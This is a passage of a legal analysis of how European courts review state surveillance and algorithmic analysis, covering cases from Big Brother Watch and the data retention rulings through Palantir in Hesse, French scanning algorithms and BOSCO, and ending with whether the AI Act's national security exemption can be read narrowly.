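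- Nothing in the law made the FRA consider privacy before it sent intelligence abroad, or check that the recipient would protect the material. The government replied that intelligence partners have a common interest in secrecy, which the judges found insufficient.
- The inspectorate handled complaints about operations it had itself supervised, and told complainants only that it had carried out an investigation.

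In this case, by contrast, the judges cited Britain's tribunal as proof that a state can protect its secrets and still give people an effective review.

The European Court of Human Rights' press release *UK surveillance regime* (2021) reports a unanimous vote on British bulk interception. The Swedish vote was 15 to 2 (European Court of Human Rights, 2021).

When a law permits secret surveillance, the European Court of Human Rights departs from the textbook form of the four-stage proportionality test. It considers together whether the surveillance is "in accordance with the law" and "necessary in a democratic society", mostly by asking whether the safeguards are good enough. A government can therefore lose without the judges deciding how serious the threat is or how many attacks the surveillance prevented.

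The judges paid much less attention to whether milder measures would have been enough. In the British case they relied on the country's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, who had studied secret material. His team had considered targeted interception, human informants and commercial security products, and had concluded that nothing could replace bulk interception. In the Swedish case the judges made the same point without naming a source.

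### Judgments since 2021

Most of the leading cases since then concern countries with nominally independent oversight bodies. In *Ekimdzhiev and Others v. Bulgaria* (2022), the European Court of Human Rights found inadequate safeguards in Bulgaria's laws on secret surveillance and on the storage of communications data. The members of the national bureau that supervised surveillance were not clearly independent of the services they oversaw. The bureau could not always obtain the files it needed and had no power to order the destruction of material.

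In May 2024, the European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Pietrzak and Bychawska-Siniarska and Others v. Poland*, a case brought by five Polish citizens, that three Polish surveillance regimes violated the right to respect for private life (*Right to respect for private life of applicants who complained*, 2024). According to EDRi's *Secret surveillance in Poland violates citizens’ privacy rights* (2024), the three regimes were covert surveillance by the police and security services, the storage of everyone's communications data, and secret surveillance under the Anti-Terrorism Act, which allowed the head of the Internal Security Agency to order surveillance of foreigners for three months without court approval.

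Polish courts had to approve ordinary covert surveillance. The ECBA (2024), an association of European defence lawyers that intervened in the case, reports that this judicial review did not make up for the missing guarantees. One reason may be a practice that the Polish data protection authority, UODO, has criticised. The police must justify their requests for surveillance, but courts approve them without giving reasons, so nobody can tell from an approval whether the judge tested the request.

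In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), the judges went beyond procedure. Russian law made messaging services store the content of all messages for six months and help the security service decrypt them. Services that used end-to-end encryption could not read the messages themselves, so they could comply only by weakening the protection of every user. The judges held that this decryption requirement was disproportionate, and that general access to the content of messages without sufficient safeguards impaired the essence of the right to privacy.

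Bulgaria lost twice in 2026. In the first case, *Green Alliance v. Bulgaria*, an environmental association challenged rules that let the head of the State Agency for National Security place undercover agents in private organisations (European Court of Human Rights, 2026). In 2018, at the agency's suggestion, the government had dropped the requirement that the organisation consent (Strasbourg Observers, 2026). BTA's *Strasbourg Court Says Bulgarian Regulations on Use of Informers Do Not Meet* reports that the court unanimously found a violation. The case shows that the requirement of safeguards also applies to human informants.

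The Court sets out its oversight requirements most fully in the second judgment, in April. In 2021 a Bulgarian minister disclosed that the authorities had been listening to politicians and activists almost around the clock. Krasimir Kanev, who chaired the Bulgarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights group, asked the security agency whether it had gathered intelligence on him or the group. The agency refused to answer, and the Bulgarian courts upheld the refusal without looking at any files.

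In *Kanev and Bulgarian Helsinki Committee v. Bulgaria* (2026), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that an agency may refuse to confirm or deny surveillance, since secrecy can be essential to its work. But a state that withholds this information must have an independent authority check whether the data processing respects the Convention. That authority must offer fair proceedings, be able to obtain all relevant material, give reasoned and binding decisions, and be effective in practice.

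The judges then examined five possible safeguards and found them all inadequate. The courts had deferred fully to the agency. The data protection commission had an unclear mandate and, in the only known case, had considered the agency's surveillance outside its remit. The surveillance bureau covered only some methods, and in Kanev's case it had only written to the services and read their replies. The parliamentary committee could not order remedies, and oversight by the government and the president was not independent. Because no safeguard was adequate, the judges did not consider whether the refusal was necessary.

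The Sofia Globe's *No effective safeguards in processing of data by Bulgaria’s intelligence services* gives the vote as five to two. According to Lexxion's *Data Protection Insider, Issue 153* (2026), the dissenting judges, Darian Pavli and Úna Ní Raifeartaigh, thought Kanev had asked about intelligence methods, not his own data. They also warned against forcing oversight of security services into the model of data protection law, because each democracy has developed its own arrangements. The majority's test leaves states free to choose the type of institution, but its wording covers any public authority that processes data in secret, including a security service that runs an AI model over its files.

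### The EU court's limits on storing data

The CJEU has limited how much data surveillance can cover, which the Strasbourg court declined to do. These cases began with *Digital Rights Ireland*, which invalidated the EU's Data Retention Directive in 2014. After the ruling, the Swedish company Tele2 stopped storing customers' data, and the Swedish regulator ordered it to start again.

In *Tele2 Sverige and Watson* (2016), the CJEU held that a state may not require general storage of traffic and location data to fight crime, even serious crime. It may require targeted storage if objective evidence links the people or places targeted to serious crime. A court or an independent authority must approve each request for access to the data beforehand, except in urgent cases. The authorities must notify the people affected once notification can no longer harm an investigation.

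The CJEU addressed national security in October 2020, in *La Quadrature du Net* and *Privacy International*. The judges defined it as the protection of the state's essential functions and society's fundamental interests, including against terrorism capable of destabilising the country. They ranked it above the fight against crime, so it can justify deeper intrusions. A state may therefore store more data when the threat is more serious, and may also use any measure permitted for lesser threats.

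| Threat | What a state may require companies to store |
|---|---|
| A serious threat to national security that is genuine and present or foreseeable | Everyone's traffic and location data, for a limited period and under independent review |
| Serious crime and serious threats to public security | Traffic and location data for particular groups or places; everyone's internet (IP) addresses for a limited period; existing data that investigators ask companies to preserve |
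| Any crime or threat to public security | Customers' identity details; since 2024, also IP addresses, if companies keep them strictly separate from other data |

A government may order general data storage to protect national security only under three conditions. First, it must have solid grounds for believing that the state faces a threat to national security, not just a general feeling of insecurity. Second, the order must last no longer than strictly necessary. The government may renew it if the threat persists, but may not make storage permanent through automatic renewals. Third, a court or an independent body with binding powers must be able to check that the threat exists and that the authorities respect the safeguards.

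Suppose a government learns in March that a terrorist network is preparing attacks and orders three months of general storage. The reviewer can ask for the intelligence behind the order. To renew it in June, the government must show that the threat persists or, if the police have arrested the network, provide evidence of another threat. Renewing the order each time by citing "the continuing terrorist danger" would look like permanent storage.

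In *Commissioner of An Garda Síochána* (2022), an Irish murder case, the CJEU also held that ordinary crime, even when particularly serious, is not a threat to national security. Police may not investigate serious crime with data that companies store only because of such a threat. Otherwise the limits on storing data for criminal investigations would mean little.

Germany tried to satisfy the CJEU by shortening storage periods. Its law required companies to store location data for four weeks and most other traffic data for ten weeks, and it excluded emails and calls to certain helplines. In *SpaceNet* (2022) the court held that this was still general storage covering everyone, and that the shorter periods did not make it lawful, because even a few weeks of such data can reveal a person's habits, movements and social contacts.

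The court has nevertheless loosened the rules for IP addresses, the numbers that identify an internet connection. A French agency used them to identify and warn people who shared copyrighted films and music. In April 2024, in a judgment again called *La Quadrature du Net*, the full court held that a state may require general storage of IP addresses to fight any crime. The companies must keep the addresses in watertight separation from other data, so that nobody can use them to reconstruct a person's private life, and an independent public authority must check the separation regularly.

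The judges observed that an IP address may be the only way to identify someone who breaks the law online. They still required independent approval once an agency's repeated checks on the same person could reveal private matters, such as political opinions or sexual orientation. In September 2026, Advocate General Szpunar based his proposal to allow wider storage on the judges' acceptance of technical separation.

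### Did the judges trade limits for procedure?

Judge Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque agreed that Britain had violated the Convention but rejected much of the majority's reasoning. In his separate opinion in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, he wrote that the judgment had "opened the gates for an electronic 'Big Brother' in Europe". He contrasted it with the rulings of the CJEU, which he called the "lighthouse for privacy rights in Europe".

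His first objections were factual. Twenty-three European states explicitly or implicitly prohibited bulk interception without specific targets, and only seven operated such systems, so he argued that any European consensus was against the practice. The majority had justified looser rules partly by assuming that bulk interception is used mainly on people abroad, but the British government admitted to making thousands of searches a week about people known or believed to be in Britain. He also cited Council of Europe reports that mass surveillance had been ineffective against terrorism. These reports conflict with the finding of Britain's Independent Reviewer, on whom the majority relied and who had seen secret evidence that the public could not check.

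In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, Judge Pinto de Albuquerque would have allowed bulk interception only with strong selectors aimed at someone under reasonable suspicion, and with a judge's approval of each selector. He pointed out that the Court had previously seen no reason to apply different principles of clarity to individual interception and to general surveillance programmes. He also doubted that the new safeguards were compulsory. The majority called them fundamental but then made a "global assessment" of the whole system, in which a strong safeguard may offset a weak one. In a further separate opinion, other judges objected that the eight criteria name the topics a law must cover but set no minimum conditions for most of them.

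Academic critics developed the same point. The legal scholar Monika Zalnieriute has called the Court's approach "procedural fetishism" because it lets a state conduct mass surveillance as long as it follows the right steps, which then make the surveillance look legitimate. The Information Law and Policy Centre's *Not So Grand* (2021) also criticises the majority for no longer treating officials' access to stored data as a separate intrusion that needed its own justification. The majority instead treated collection and access as parts of one process that becomes more intrusive as it goes on. Van der Sloot put the criticism as a question in the title of his paper, *Does the Grand Chamber Set Back the Clock in Mass Surveillance Cases*.

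The applicants were more positive. Big Brother Watch's *UK mass surveillance found unlawful by Europe's highest human rights court* (2021) stressed that bulk surveillance throughout Europe would now need prior independent approval. Centrum för rättvisa had never asked for a ban. Its head, Fredrik Bergman, said that surveillance plays a vital role in keeping people safe but must have robust safeguards.

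The judges' reasoning supports a reply to the critics, which is that procedural safeguards leave the necessity test to someone who has the evidence. In the Swedish case, they wrote that their role was to review the system a state had chosen, not to prescribe an ideal model of signals intelligence. In the British case, they observed that narrow legal grounds protect nobody unless someone checks that officials stay within them. An international court hears a case years after the events, usually without the secret files, so it cannot easily judge whether a particular operation justified the intrusion on privacy. But it can tell whether an independent person who had the files made that decision, and whether a complainant can obtain a binding answer.

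This reply explains a good deal, and the *Kanev* judgment strengthens it, because the judges there checked what each body had done. But the reply has two weaknesses. If the law sets no outer limit, an independent authoriser has little basis for deciding whether bulk interception is "necessary" for national security, and may approve nearly every request. The CJEU's rulings also show that judges can enforce substantive limits. The court struck down storage periods of ten weeks and refused to treat murder as a national security threat, though whether governments later complied is a separate question.

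The CJEU could judge scope more easily, however, because a duty on phone companies to store data appears in a published law, where judges can see how many people it covers and for how long. The reach of an interception programme is mostly secret. An exemption in an AI law resembles the storage duty in this respect, since anyone can read how much it leaves out, but the evidence for needing the exemption remains hidden.

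### What the two courts' tests share

Both courts require published law to set out the existence and limits of a surveillance power, though its targets and techniques may stay secret. The Strasbourg court accepted a British code of practice as part of the law because the government had published it and Parliament had approved it. It was less satisfied that Britain disclosed storage periods only during the litigation, and that Sweden set out the duty to keep records of searches only in internal instructions.

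The law must also state a purpose that officials can check a request against. Sweden's eight purposes, which include foreign military threats and the spread of weapons of mass destruction, easily met this requirement. The CJEU goes further by ranking purposes, and a purpose's rank determines how much data the state may have and what the police may later do with it.

Both courts also require independent approval or review, but at different stages. For bulk interception, the Strasbourg court requires approval before the operation starts, from a body that need not be a court but must be independent of the government. For general storage of data, the CJEU requires that a court or independent body be able to review the order, and it requires prior approval only for access to the data. Both courts allow exceptions in urgent cases.

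Approval at the start cannot show what officials do later, so supervision has to continue. The European Court of Human Rights expects the services to keep detailed records at each stage and inspectors to use them. It has looked at the number of inspections as well as the inspectors' legal powers. The CJEU requires governments to justify each renewal, which serves a similar function because the original threat may have passed.

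Redress afterwards is the hardest of the five demands to reconcile with secrecy. The CJEU wants the authorities to tell people they were under surveillance once it is safe. The European Court of Human Rights accepts that this may never happen in foreign intelligence, and lets a state offer a complaints body instead. Anyone who suspects surveillance must be able to complain without proof, and the body must be able to see the files and order the deletion of unlawful material. It must also give reasons for its decisions, if necessary only to a lawyer with security clearance.

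## How have courts applied these tests to algorithms and AI?

Software determines much of what officials learn from the data they collect. An analyst might read a few hundred messages in a week, while a program can compare every passenger on every flight with a profile. European courts now treat automated analysis as an intrusion that the state must justify separately from collecting the data, and some have set conditions for the software.

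### Screening air passengers

The EU's Passenger Name Record Directive of 2016 requires airlines to send their booking records, including the route, payment details and baggage, to national police units whenever a flight enters or leaves the EU. Each unit's software checks every passenger against police databases and against "pre-determined criteria", a profile of features that officials associate with terrorists or serious criminals. Belgium's law implementing the directive also covered travel within the EU. The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group, challenged that law, and Belgium's Constitutional Court asked the CJEU whether the directive itself respected fundamental rights.

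In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the CJEU found that the EU directive on passenger records intruded seriously on privacy and applied the strict necessity test. It upheld the directive, but only by reading it narrowly. According to the court's press release, *The Court considers that respect for fundamental rights requires that the powers* (2022), a state may not screen travel within the EU unless it faces a genuine and present or foreseeable terrorist threat. The court also barred states from keeping every passenger's records for five years. After six months, police may keep only the records of passengers with an objective link to terrorism or serious crime.

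The judges then held that, because the directive requires "pre-determined" criteria, states may not use self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. *A Directive altered beyond recognition* quotes their second reason, which is that AI can be so opaque that nobody can work out why a program flagged a particular passenger. That could deprive the passenger of an effective remedy, which the EU Charter guarantees.

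A passenger flagged by the program may be searched or questioned at the airport. She needs to know enough about how the program works to decide whether to challenge this. If she goes to court, both she and the judge must be able to examine the criteria and the program's operation. The state can withhold them from her if disclosure would threaten state security, but not from the judge. If even the program's operators cannot explain why it flagged her, the judge cannot carry out this review.

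The judges also required an officer to check each match individually before anyone acted on it. They had evidence that in 2018 and 2019 human reviewers rejected the matches for at least five of every six people the software flagged.

The ban covers programs that keep changing their own criteria. A company could instead train a model on past cases, fix its settings and ask officials to approve it. That model would no longer change its own criteria, so the first objection might not apply. The second still would, because a fixed neural network can be as hard to explain as one that keeps learning.

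The campaign group EDRi regretted in *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* (2022) that the CJEU had upheld the directive. In October 2023 the Belgian Constitutional Court applied the CJEU's ruling and annulled parts of the Belgian law.

### Police databases in Hesse and Hamburg

German police forces hold many separate databases, with records of suspects but also of witnesses, victims and people who reported a crime. Hesse bought software from the American company Palantir that searches these databases together and shows connections between people, places and events, and its police used it thousands of times a year. Hamburg had passed a similar law but had not yet used it. GFF, a German group that brings civil liberties cases, challenged both laws with other organisations. GFF's *Trojans for the Office for the Protection of the Constitution* names the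 German Journalists' Union among its partners in the Hamburg complaint.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held in its *Judgment of the First Senate of 16 February 2023* (2023) that automated analysis of stored data limits the rights of everyone whose data the police process, even if the police obtained all of it lawfully. The severity of the limit depends partly on how they collected the data. Information from a tapped phone remains sensitive, and the police may not freely use it for a new purpose.

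The analysis is also an intrusion in its own right because it can produce knowledge that none of the files contained. Suppose a woman reported a stolen bicycle, witnessed a fight a year later, and once lent her car to a man the police now suspect of dealing drugs. Each record reveals little about her, but software that joins them could present her as the man's associate.

The judges held that the severity of this second intrusion depends on the kinds and quantity of data and on the method of analysis. A search for one name in two databases adds little to what an officer could do by hand, while a program that looks for unknown patterns in every database, or rates how dangerous a person is, adds a great deal. If a law permits such far-reaching analysis, the police may use it only to protect especially important interests, such as life or liberty, and only when facts point to a sufficiently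 specific danger. Legislators who want a lower threshold must limit the data or the methods.

Lawmakers can apply this version of the proportionality test while they draft. The Hesse and Hamburg laws set few limits on data or methods, yet let the police run analyses to prevent future crimes before any specific danger was apparent.

The judges allowed self-learning systems, but only with special safeguards. They feared that such a system could move so far from its original programming that officials could no longer check how it reached its results, and the state would lose control of it. They also warned that private companies or foreign states supplying the software might manipulate it unnoticed or gain access to the data.

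Hesse's program was not a self-learning system. But bidt's *Artificial intelligence in court* notes that the Hessian law was worded broadly enough to permit AI, so the judges set their standards on the assumption that the police would use it. A claimant can therefore challenge such a law without first finding out which model an agency runs, which is a large advantage when the system is secret.

The court declared the Hamburg provision void (Bundesgesetzblatt, *Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts*, 2023). It left the Hessian provision in force, with restrictions, until the end of September 2023, and Hesse rewrote it that summer. Other states continued with their plans. On the day of the ruling, Bavaria's interior minister, Joachim Herrmann, said he would seek a legal basis for a similar police system called VeRA and tell the state parliament what a research institute had found in its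 review of the source code (Euro Security, 2023). Bavaria passed its law in 2024, and GFF challenged it in July 2025. GFF had already filed a complaint against a comparable law in North Rhine-Westphalia.

### Facial recognition in the Moscow metro

In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police found pictures of the journey on a public Telegram channel, identified him and arrested him in the metro a week later. A court fined him for failing to notify the authorities of a one-man demonstration. He said the police had used facial recognition, first on the pictures and then through the metro's cameras.

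In *Glukhin v. Russia* (July 2023), the European Court of Human Rights accepted Glukhin's claim that police had used facial recognition to identify him. Russia had not explained how officers identified him so quickly, its law did not require them to record their use of the technology, and he had no other way to prove they had used it. This inference matters as much as the result, because secret processing would be almost impossible to challenge if courts insisted on proof of it.

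The court found that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to privacy and free expression. It strongly doubted that Russian law regulated facial recognition well enough, but it did not decide the case on that ground. It held that using the technology on Glukhin was not "necessary in a democratic society", because live facial recognition required the highest level of justification and he had committed a minor offence that involved no violence and endangered no one.

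In the bulk interception cases, the same court had mostly asked whether the safeguards were adequate. Here it could judge whether the police action was necessary, because it knew what the police had done and how trivial their reason was. Governments rarely give judges such a simple case, and an army or intelligence service would normally claim a much more serious aim.

Russia had left the Council of Europe in 2022. The court could still rule on earlier events, but Russia no longer carried out its judgments.

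### British attempts to measure intrusion

Officials who want to use a new analytical tool must judge how intrusive it is before any case reaches a court. Janjeva, Calder and Oswald offered a method for doing this in *Privacy Intrusion and National Security in the Age of AI* (2023), a study for the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. Under their method, officials consider six factors: the datasets, the results, human inspection, the design of the tool, data management, and timeliness and resources.

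An agency might, for example, want software to find messages about a planned bombing in a large store of intercepted traffic. Under this method, it would ask how many people unconnected with the plot appear in the store, how often the software flags the wrong person, how many messages an analyst would then read, and whether the agency can explain and test the tool. It would also consider what would happen without the software, because ten analysts reading messages at random might intrude on more people and still find the plot too late.

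Automation can therefore reduce intrusion as well as increase it. The CJEU treats automated processing as an interference in itself, and the German judges rejected, for police databases, some officials' argument that nobody's privacy suffers until a human reads a message. The stronger argument for automation is that a precise tool may be the less restrictive measure that the necessity test requires. To make that argument, an agency has to test the tool and measure its error rates.

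The Technology Advisory Panel, which advises Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner, has also produced an aid for assessing proportionality when public bodies use AI for surveillance. Such methods do not bind a court, but they create a written record of why officials thought a tool was necessary, which an inspector or judge can later compare with what the tool did.

### France's algorithms

Since 2015, French law has allowed the intelligence services to request automated scanning of communications data on telecom networks for patterns that might be weak signals of a threat, without starting from a suspect. In 2020, the CJEU's first *La Quadrature du Net* judgment allowed this kind of automated analysis of everyone's traffic and location data only if the state meets the conditions for general storage of that data, including a serious threat to national security and independent review.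 The models must also be specific and reliable, and a person must re-examine each positive result before the authorities act on it.

French senator Muriel Jourda traces how France kept and widened the technique (Jourda (2026), in *Avis sur le projet de loi actualisant la programmation militaire*). Parliament made the experiment permanent in 2021 and let the software scan full web addresses (URLs) as well. It later extended the permitted purposes beyond terrorism to include national defence and foreign interference, with both additions lasting until July 2028. In 2025 it tried to add organised crime through a law against drug trafficking. Noémie Levain of the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net objected to the surveillance measures in a submission to the Constitutional Council, which reviews French legislation (Levain (2025), in *Contribution extérieure sur la loi « visant à sortir la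 France du piège*).

On 12 June 2025 the Council struck down the extension to organised crime. It also struck down the existing provisions on URLs, which it had never reviewed because nobody had referred the 2021 law to it. Like other communications data, a URL shows where a request goes, but it can also contain the words someone typed into a search engine. The Council objected that large-scale analysis of such data could reveal the content of correspondence, and that Parliament had not put sufficient limits on that analysis. It did not hold that the services could never scan URLs.

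Parliament soon restored both powers, with more safeguards. Article 32 of French Parliament's *LOI no 2026-791 du 16 août 2026* (2026) allows the software to use URLs only where strictly necessary, and only in three situations. The address must lead to material connected with the threat, or to a resource that there are serious reasons to think someone is using for it, or have technical features that may reveal it. Under the same article:

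- The intelligence oversight commission has 30 days to give an opinion on a new algorithm, or 45 if it uses URLs. Previously it had 72 hours.
- If the commission misses the deadline, the prime minister may authorise the algorithm, but nobody may run it until the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, has ruled.
- Only a unit under the prime minister may run the software. It must destroy unflagged data immediately, and the services need separate permission to identify the people behind an alert.
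- The first authorisation lasts two months. A request to renew it must report the number of alerts and analyse their relevance, and must justify again any use of URLs.

The renewal rule is the most useful of these because it makes the services produce evidence. If an algorithm generates 400 alerts in two months and none helps an investigation, the commission can ask why the services should keep using it.

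The main dispute over necessity was whether the software needed whole URLs. Parliament's intelligence delegation considered a milder measure, scanning only the part of the address that shows where a request goes, but rejected it as technically impracticable and likely to make the tool largely useless. Opposition deputies Iordanoff, Amirshahi and colleagues criticized the category of "technical features" as too broad and proposed deleting it in *Amendement N°CL21*, which failed. The telecoms regulator Arcep described the return of URL scanning as limited.

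The extension to organised crime is harder to reconcile with EU law, because the CJEU allows general automated analysis only for threats to national security, which do not include even serious crime. In the committee of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, the extension's defenders called drug trafficking a systemic threat to the rule of law. The new law leaves terrorism as the only permitted purpose from July 2029, so the wider powers may expire before the CJEU considers them. Parliament had already moved the expiry date for defence and foreign interference back by a year. It also told the government to report on those purposes before 1 July 2026, but the law was signed six weeks after that date.

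### Spain's source code case

The Spanish government uses a program called BOSCO to decide who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills. In 2018, Civio, a foundation that campaigns for open government, asked for the program's source code. *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability* (Prabu and Wisniak, 2026) reports that the government refused on grounds of national security.

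A lower court sided with the government. According to the order admitting Civio's appeal, it reasoned that disclosing source code makes any vulnerabilities more dangerous and that hiding the code stops attackers from studying it (Tribunal Supremo's *ATS 14188/2024* (2024)). The Supreme Court reversed that decision in September 2025. It held that judges must weigh the competing interests when applying limits on access to public information, and that in this case the balance favoured releasing the code (Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025)).

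Prabu and Wisniak present the ruling as a rejection of a national security justification, and Civio calls it a landmark for algorithmic transparency. Prabu and Wisniak may overstate the ruling, because the argument before the judges was mainly about hackers attacking a benefits program, not an intelligence operation. The refusal to disclose also limited a right that Spain's transparency law gave Civio, and was not an exemption from that law.

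The BOSCO ruling still matters for AI because almost any agency could make the same security argument. All software has flaws, so publishing any program's code might help an attacker. If that risk were enough to justify withholding code, the state could keep every algorithm secret. For a military system, a judge could look for a compromise, such as showing the code to an inspector with security clearance. The judges in BOSCO did not need one because the program's rules decided who received a public benefit, and the public had a strong interest in reading them.

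Serbia has no such ruling. Prabu and Wisniak report that its government rejected the equality commissioner's request to see an algorithm used in social services, and also cited national security.

### Using a model and building one

Prabu and Wisniak ask whether rulings rooted in electronic communications can extend to AI systems. They already extend to AI systems that analyze personal data. The Hessian case concerned police files and the Moscow case concerned photographs, and neither depended on a duty imposed on a phone company.

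All the rulings except BOSCO concerned software that processed people's data, and BOSCO concerned access to a program's workings. None addressed the safety of building a powerful model, and no claimant asked a court to decide whether a developer had tested a model for dangerous capabilities, protected it against theft or reported a serious failure.

Some of the German judges' reasoning comes close to those questions. They worried about losing control of self-learning systems and about interference by suppliers, as frontier AI developers do. But they raised these concerns because the police would apply the software to citizens' records. If the same supplier built a model only to plan the army's supply routes, its flaws could be just as serious, but nobody could bring the Hessian complaint.

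A claimant might try to extend Hesse to frontier AI through training data, which includes what ordinary people have written about themselves. Someone whose posts were used to train a military model could argue that processing them limited her rights. If she won, the court could order limits on the data. It would have no reason to ask whether the finished model could help someone design a pathogen, because that danger does not depend on whether her posts were in the training set.

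## Can courts read the security exemptions narrowly?

Only a safety law requires a developer to test a dangerous model, so anyone asking a court to enforce that duty must show that the law applies despite its security exemption. In the EU, the argument starts from Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, under which national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State".

The CJEU has rejected the argument, often made by governments, that this sentence puts security beyond the reach of EU law. Under its settled case law, a state cannot make EU law inapplicable merely by adopting a measure to protect national security. Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou (2024), in *National Security and New Forms of Surveillance*, add that a government must give specific proof that it needs to depart from an EU obligation. In 2015, for example, the EU decided to move asylum seekers out of Italy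 and Greece, and Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic refused to take them, partly on security grounds. In 2020 the CJEU held that the three countries could have turned away a particular applicant on evidence that he was dangerous, but could not ignore the whole scheme because of a general worry about security.

This rule stops a government from ignoring an EU law that covers its conduct, but it helps much less when the law itself excludes that conduct, as the AI Act does.

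### Duties on companies and the state's own acts

The CJEU faced an exclusion of this kind in *Privacy International* (2020). Telecoms companies had to give British intelligence agencies bulk data on phone calls and internet use when a minister ordered it. A campaign group challenged the practice, and the British government argued that EU law did not apply.

Two provisions of the EU's directive on electronic privacy seemed to conflict. Article 1(3) excluded state activities concerning security and defence from the directive's scope. Article 15(1) allowed states to restrict customers' rights for national security, but only where the restriction was necessary and proportionate. If Article 1(3) had excluded everything connected with security, the national security part of Article 15(1) would have had no purpose.

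The judges reconciled the two provisions by asking whose activity a measure regulates. As the legal blog EU Law Analysis (2020) explains, they confined the exclusion to activities of state authorities that are "unrelated to fields in which individuals are active". Private companies run phone networks, so an order that makes a company store or hand over data falls under the directive. In *La Quadrature du Net*, decided the same day, the court said that if a state intercepts messages itself without imposing a duty on a provider, the directive does not apply, and people must rely on national law and the European Convention on Human Rights.

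A ministerial order to a phone company has to satisfy the EU's proportionality test, but an agency that taps the cable with its own equipment does not, even if it obtains the same records. Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou welcome the result in *Privacy International* but find the reasoning circular. In 2009 the CJEU had treated data storage as a commercial activity, separate from later use by the police. From 2016 it treated storage and access as parts of one activity, because companies stored the data only so that the authorities could use it.

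The two scholars also think that the rulings miss newer forms of surveillance. An intelligence service might buy analysis software like the Palantir program in Hesse, or use Pegasus to break into a phone directly. In both cases a private company supplies the tool, but no phone company has to do anything, so a narrow reading of the rulings leaves the surveillance outside EU law. Douwe Korff, a human rights lawyer whom they discuss, favours a wider reading in which EU law still applies because intelligence services share data with bodies it binds, such as the police. Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou consider that reading debatable and would prefer judges to ask whose rights the surveillance affects instead of who carries it out.

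An AI developer that sells to a defence ministry is in a different legal position from the maker of Pegasus. The ePrivacy Directive regulates companies that carry messages, which the spyware maker does not do, whereas the AI Act regulates companies that put AI on the market, as the developer does. If the Act had only protected the member states' powers over national security, as Spain suggested in 2023, judges could have reasoned as they did in *Privacy International* and kept the developer's duties in force.

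### Did lawmakers overrule the court?

The AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for security purposes, "regardless of the type of entity" involved. In her Verfassungsblog essay, Vogiatzoglou writes that this "arguably" conflicts with CJEU case law. The court had confined the national security exception to purely governmental activity, and the Act extends it to private companies. She treats the court's case law as part of the EU's primary law, which ranks above ordinary legislation, so on her view the case law should prevail. She adds that a future ruling could bring the Act back into line.

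Her argument depends on whether the judges were interpreting an EU treaty or a directive. Lawmakers cannot legislate around the CJEU's interpretation of a treaty, but they can respond to its interpretation of a directive by changing the directive or writing the next law differently. The court distinguished between companies and the state mainly by reading Articles 1(3) and 15(1) of one directive together, and the exemption in the AI Act has no equivalent of Article 15(1).

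An older case supports this counterargument. In 2006 the CJEU held that the EU's 1995 data protection directive did not cover transfers of passenger data to the American authorities to help fight terrorism, even though private airlines had collected and sent the data. Governments relied on this ruling in *Privacy International*, but the court distinguished it because the 1995 directive had excluded security-related processing in general terms, regardless of who carried it out. The exclusion in Article 2(3) of the AI Act expressly applies regardless of the type of entity, so on the court's reasoning it covers private companies too.

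The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights offers another way to defend Vogiatzoglou's conclusion, because the surveillance rulings also rest on the Charter's rights to privacy and data protection, which lawmakers cannot repeal by ordinary legislation. However, Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou report that Eleni Kosta thinks the Charter does not apply where national security takes a matter out of EU law, while Marcin Rojszczak thinks the CJEU's limits on intrusions into privacy survive a change in the statute. Rojszczak's view matters in practice for personal data, because general EU data protection law still applies where a company subject to it collected the data. It does not help someone who wants a model tested, because the CJEU has never recognised a Charter right to that.

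A bolder claimant could challenge the exemption itself. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the CJEU struck down an exemption in an EU law against sex discrimination that let states allow insurers to charge men and women different premiums indefinitely. The court held that lawmakers could choose when to act on equality, but once they had acted, they had to pursue their aim coherently. The claimant could argue that the AI Act, which is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, is incoherent if it ignores some of the most dangerous uses of AI. She would probably lose, because the insurance exemption allowed the very discrimination that the Charter forbids, and EU lawmakers can defend the AI Act's exemption by pointing to a treaty provision that assigns national security to the states.

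### Airports, helicopters and soldiers

Judges have had more success narrowing exemptions whose wording left room for interpretation. The CJEU's *World Wildlife Fund (WWF) and Others v Autonome Provinz Bozen and Others* (1999) concerned a military airfield near Bolzano in northern Italy. The provincial government approved its conversion into a commercial airport. Residents and two environmental groups objected that nobody had carried out the environmental assessment an EU directive required. The project's defenders replied that the directive did not cover "projects serving national defence purposes" and that the airport would still have military uses.

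The judges held that the exclusion, as an exception, had to be read narrowly. Only projects that mainly served national defence could be excluded from assessment, so a mainly commercial airport could not. This reading favoured the claimants, but it would help them little under the AI Act, which already requires a system to serve security purposes "exclusively". If an air force accounts for 90 percent of a system's use and a civilian airport for the rest, the system is not wholly exempt, whereas an airfield with the same division of use would have been.

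EU lawmakers later rewrote the defence exemption from environmental assessment. Since 2014, a state may exempt a project whose sole purpose is defence only if it judges, case by case, that an assessment would harm that purpose. The same lawmakers could have written the AI exemption this way.

Courts have long dealt with a similar question in defence procurement. Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets a state take the measures it "considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in the arms trade. Italy relied on it for decades to buy helicopters from the manufacturer Agusta without inviting other bids, partly to protect confidential information. In 2008 the CJEU held that Italy could not use the article for helicopters that would mostly do civilian work and might never serve a military purpose. It also found that Italy had not explained why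 other manufacturers would keep the information less secure. This second finding is a necessity argument, because it concerns whether the state could have protected its secrets and still followed the law.

Four years later the court considered a turntable that the Finnish armed forces had bought for electromagnetic measurements. Similar equipment had civilian uses, so the army's intention to use the turntable for military purposes was not enough to make it military equipment. Its own characteristics had to be specifically military, for instance because the manufacturer had designed or substantially modified it for the army. By that standard, an off-the-shelf AI assistant does not become military equipment when an army starts using it, but a model that a company has extensively retrained to plan air strikes might.

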